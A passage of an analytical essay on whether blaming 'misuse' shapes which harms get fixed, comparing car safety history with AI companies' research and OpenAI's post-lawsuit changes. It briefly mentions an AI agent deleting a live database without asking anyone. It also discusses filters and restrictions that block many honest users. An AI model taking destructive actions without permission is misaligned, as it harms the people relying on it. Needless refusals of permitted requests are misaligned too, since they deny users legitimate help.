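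Simons and colleagues add that seat belt use rose over the period. Only about one American in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s, although every new car had them, and about nine in ten did in 2019. State laws requiring belt use contributed greatly to the increase. Seat belts, the most valuable vehicle repair, therefore depended on changing drivers' behavior as well.

According to the trade magazine ISHN, the injury researcher Leon Robertson credited safety measures of all kinds, including vehicle design, belt laws and action against drunk driving, with preventing a total of 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015. That is nearly ten times an earlier government figure for a similar period. The gap makes it unwise to rely on any exact number, but by even the lower estimates the vehicle standards were a great success.

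### When blaming the driver was right

Blaming behaviour can lead to strong fixes, and drunk driving is the best example. From about 1980, campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving blamed drunk drivers. States then raised the drinking age, lowered the legal alcohol limit and enforced both. Deaths in crashes with a drunk driver fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to 10,000 in 2019.

Safer cars account for some of that fall, but they protect people in sober crashes too. The share of road deaths that involved a drunk driver fell from 48% to 28%, and only something specific to drinking can explain most of that drop. NHTSA estimates that higher drinking ages alone saved about 32,000 lives between 1975 and 2017.

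Police enforced these measures with penalties, unlike the old appeals for careful driving. The nearest equivalents in AI are fraud prosecutions and identity checks for people who want to use dangerous features. An instruction in a manual to check the output is closer to the old appeals.

Changing the car also helps reduce drunk driving, even though the driver is plainly at fault. Many courts order offenders to install a device that tests their breath before the engine will start, and repeat offences fall by about two-thirds while the device is installed.

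### What AI researchers work on

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about better ways to train models on human feedback. Another 24% was about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. If the misuse account governed what AI developers repair, they would presumably have aimed most of their safety research at criminals and rule-breakers instead.

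The categories closest to misuse were robustness to unusual inputs, tests for dangerous abilities, and "unlearning", which makes a model worse at dangerous tasks. Together they had 21 papers, about a quarter of the total, and some of that work also deals with ordinary failure.

Publications are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may keep research on defences private so that attackers can't study it. They also left out work on systems already in use, where much of the effort against misuse takes place.

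Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) did include such work in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with the high-risk areas they searched for, which included medicine, finance, misinformation, hallucination and persuasion.

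These percentages are less damning than they sound. They are shares of all the generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, so 4% means about 67 company papers out of 1,527 after adjusting for shared authorship. Strauss and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and "misinformation" covered both phishing and honest mistakes, so their categories can't separate misuse from failure.

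Strauss and colleagues write that companies' occasional disclosures about risk focus almost entirely on malicious use. Yet only four papers in the study's collection dealt with moderation or filtering, the everyday defences against such use, and the companies' researchers mostly published on the models themselves. This is evidence against a tight link between how companies describe harm and what they fix, but it is weak because much defensive work may stay private.

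Newer studies of conference papers have partly conflicting results. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The share of that research on robustness, defences, limits on capabilities and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%.

That looks as if researchers were paying more attention to attackers. But recorded misuse also rose in those years as image and voice generators spread, so they could have been responding to that rise. This is less likely given that only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on systems in actual use. Researchers who set their priorities by what was going wrong would surely have studied such systems more often.

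Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched recent conference papers and the technical documents of seven American and Chinese model families. In the papers, false information and discrimination got the most attention, and malicious actors came third. But Silva and Oduro found almost nothing about race in safety research. Much of this contradiction comes from definitions, because Chalkidis and Søgaard treated discrimination as a safety topic, whereas Silva and Oduro counted it separately, under ethics.

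Both teams found large gaps where a harm has no attacker. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for papers on damage to people's thinking or mental health, such as losing a skill by relying on AI or becoming dependent on a chatbot. They found ten among about 18,000 papers in 2025, none of them about lost skills.

Silva and Oduro add that most developers' safety frameworks set no threshold at which discrimination would oblige the company to act. The two exceptions they name are the chip designer NVIDIA, which requires an ethics committee to review a risk of large-scale unlawful discrimination, and the Canadian developer Cohere, which covers harm in "ordinary, non-malicious use". A company can evidently include such harm in its framework if it wants to.

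### What OpenAI changed while it pleaded misuse

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August 2025. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on 2 September (Yu, 2025, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*) and released them before the end of the month. In its answer, filed in November, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused the product. The changes OpenAI has made or announced so far differ in who has to do the work.

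| Change | When | Who has to do something |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how and at what hours a teenager can use ChatGPT | Released 29 September 2025 | A parent |
| Alerts when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress | Released 29 September 2025 | OpenAI, then a parent |
| Conversations that show acute distress go to a more careful model | Announced September 2025 | OpenAI |
| Software that estimates a user's age | Announced September 2025 | OpenAI, and adults whom it mistakes for children |
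| A trusted contact whom ChatGPT can notify about an adult | Announced February 2026 | The user and the contact |
| Tests that simulate long conversations about mental health | Announced February 2026 | OpenAI |

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) describes the first two changes, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes the last two. The new tests matter because OpenAI had already said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If OpenAI had believed the harm came only from a user's misuse, it would have had little reason to write the tests.

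OpenAI's legal account therefore didn't stop it from changing the design. American rules of evidence make such changes easier in negligence cases, where a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was at fault, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. In 1974 California's highest court refused to extend that protection to strict liability cases. The Raines may be able to cite the new controls as evidence that a safer ChatGPT was possible, and OpenAI made the changes despite that risk.

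It is harder to say that the lawsuit caused these changes. Carrier Management dates them to "the wake of the suit", but there were other pressures in the same weeks. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta also tightened its rules, after its chatbots were criticized for flirting with children. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September. OpenAI may also have planned some of the changes earlier. The suit and the publicity probably brought them forward, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

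In two other disputes, the company also blamed users and then changed its own product or practice. X blamed the people who prompted Grok and restricted its image tools within about two weeks. Amazon blamed user error for its outage and then required a second person to review access to live systems.

Newspapers around the world also covered all three cases. A small firm that loses $48,000 to a fake invoice won't make headlines, and its vendor can call the loss fraud without facing further questions. If publicity forces repairs, the misuse account would have its largest effect on losses too small to attract coverage. These three cases aren't enough to confirm this, because nobody has tracked the cases that got no coverage.

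The misuse account may also have influenced the form of the repairs. Two of OpenAI's first changes rely on a parent to set limits or respond to an alert. These are useful, but they don't help adults or teenagers whose parents never link their account. OpenAI has reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures in its February update on how many use the controls or on whether fewer people come to harm.

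### Other reasons for the same repairs

A fix is easier to specify when the culprit is known, since testers can attack a filter and count how often they get through. Designing a test for whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier over a year is much harder. Chalkidis and Søgaard call this difference tangibility. They also suggest that researchers prefer topics where they expect quick progress, and that companies prefer work that keeps them within the law and makes customers trust the product. They acknowledge that these explanations rest heavily on their own perception.

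Commercial value explains the topics of the company papers better than the misuse account does. Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, and more papers were about it than about any other category. False statements also occur without a malicious user, but they annoy paying customers, and developers work hard to reduce them.

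Governments already have police forces, defence laboratories and budgets for protection against enemies and criminals, so a minister can fund work on AI-enabled attacks without creating a new institution. This could lead to many safeguards against misuse even if officials fully understood that AI systems also fail without being misused.

The British institute's change of name in 2025 is AI's closest parallel to the events of 1966, because the description changed while the technology stayed much the same. The institute kept working on loss of control, which is evidence against the new description having a strong effect. But it also dropped its work on bias, and difficulty can't explain that, because bias is easier to measure than a future model's loyalty. The new description, or the politics behind it, probably changed what the institute worked on.

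One biological attack could do more damage than thousands of wrong answers, so a mismatch between repairs and incident counts is, by itself, weak evidence that the misuse account determines what gets fixed. The evidence would be stronger if the mismatch remained after adjusting for severity, but researchers can't yet rate severity reliably.

Some failures may go unfixed because nobody knows how to fix them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that no company had shown a credible plan to prevent either catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and none scored above a D for existential safety. But the lack of a known fix applies to both dangers, so it can't explain a preference for tackling misuse. It also doesn't excuse ordinary failures that have known fixes, such as letting an agent delete a live database without asking anyone.

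The hardest objection to answer is that the account may be a result rather than a cause. If Nader was right about the safety councils, the carmakers' wish to avoid expensive changes produced both the talk about drivers and the money for driver campaigns, and removing the talk would have changed little. But in 1966 the public's view of crashes changed, and the law changed with it, while the carmakers' interests stayed the same. That suggests the account had some effect of its own, at least once it reached Congress and the television audience.

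A researcher could test this more directly by studying AI incidents that involved both an attacker and a weak design. She would record whether the first news reports blamed the attacker or the design, then check a year later whether the vendor had changed the product. She would need to compare incidents of similar size and publicity, and she would need the vendors' release notes or cooperation. If vendors changed their products equally often in both groups, describing the harm as misuse would matter much less than critics of that description suppose.

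### What safeguards cost honest users

Fixes aimed at misuse also hinder people who mean no harm, and the burden grows quickly when honest users far outnumber criminals. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, 100 of them from people planning harm (these numbers are invented).

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 95% of harmful requests, blocks 1% of honest ones | 95 | 9,999 |
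| Strict: catches 99% of harmful requests, blocks 5% of honest ones | 99 | 49,995 |

The strict filter stops four more harmful requests a day, but it also blocks about 40,000 additional honest ones. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $2 of somebody's time, the extra protection costs about $80,000 a day, or $20,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

Spending a large sum to stop one harmful request would be absurd for phishing emails, since most of them earn a criminal nothing. It could be worthwhile for work on dangerous viruses. If a request had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, stopping it would be worth $1 million on average. This calculation assumes that a blocked person gives up, but a determined one may rephrase the question or use another company's model.

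Carmakers and regulators also learned about this trade-off. For the 1974 model year, NHTSA's rules led manufacturers to sell cars that wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The device was a sensible response to low belt use, but it also stopped drivers who had a bag of groceries on the passenger seat. Owners were furious, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. Air bags save fewer lives than seat belts would if everyone wore them, but they don't stop anyone from driving.

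Safeguards for vulnerable people can burden other users in the same way as safeguards against criminals. Ars Technica's *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* describes adult users who objected to OpenAI's new restrictions. But dozens of suicide-prevention experts wanted the company to go further and faster, and the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called some of the changes helpful. OpenAI had said it would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure of their age, so some adults could lose features until they proved their age.

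In October 2025 Sam Altman conceded that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people with no mental health problems, and said that OpenAI would relax them in most cases. Age checks let the company keep strict rules for teenagers while loosening them for adults. But many of the users in the lawsuits against OpenAI were adults, so an age check would have identified them as adults and let them continue.
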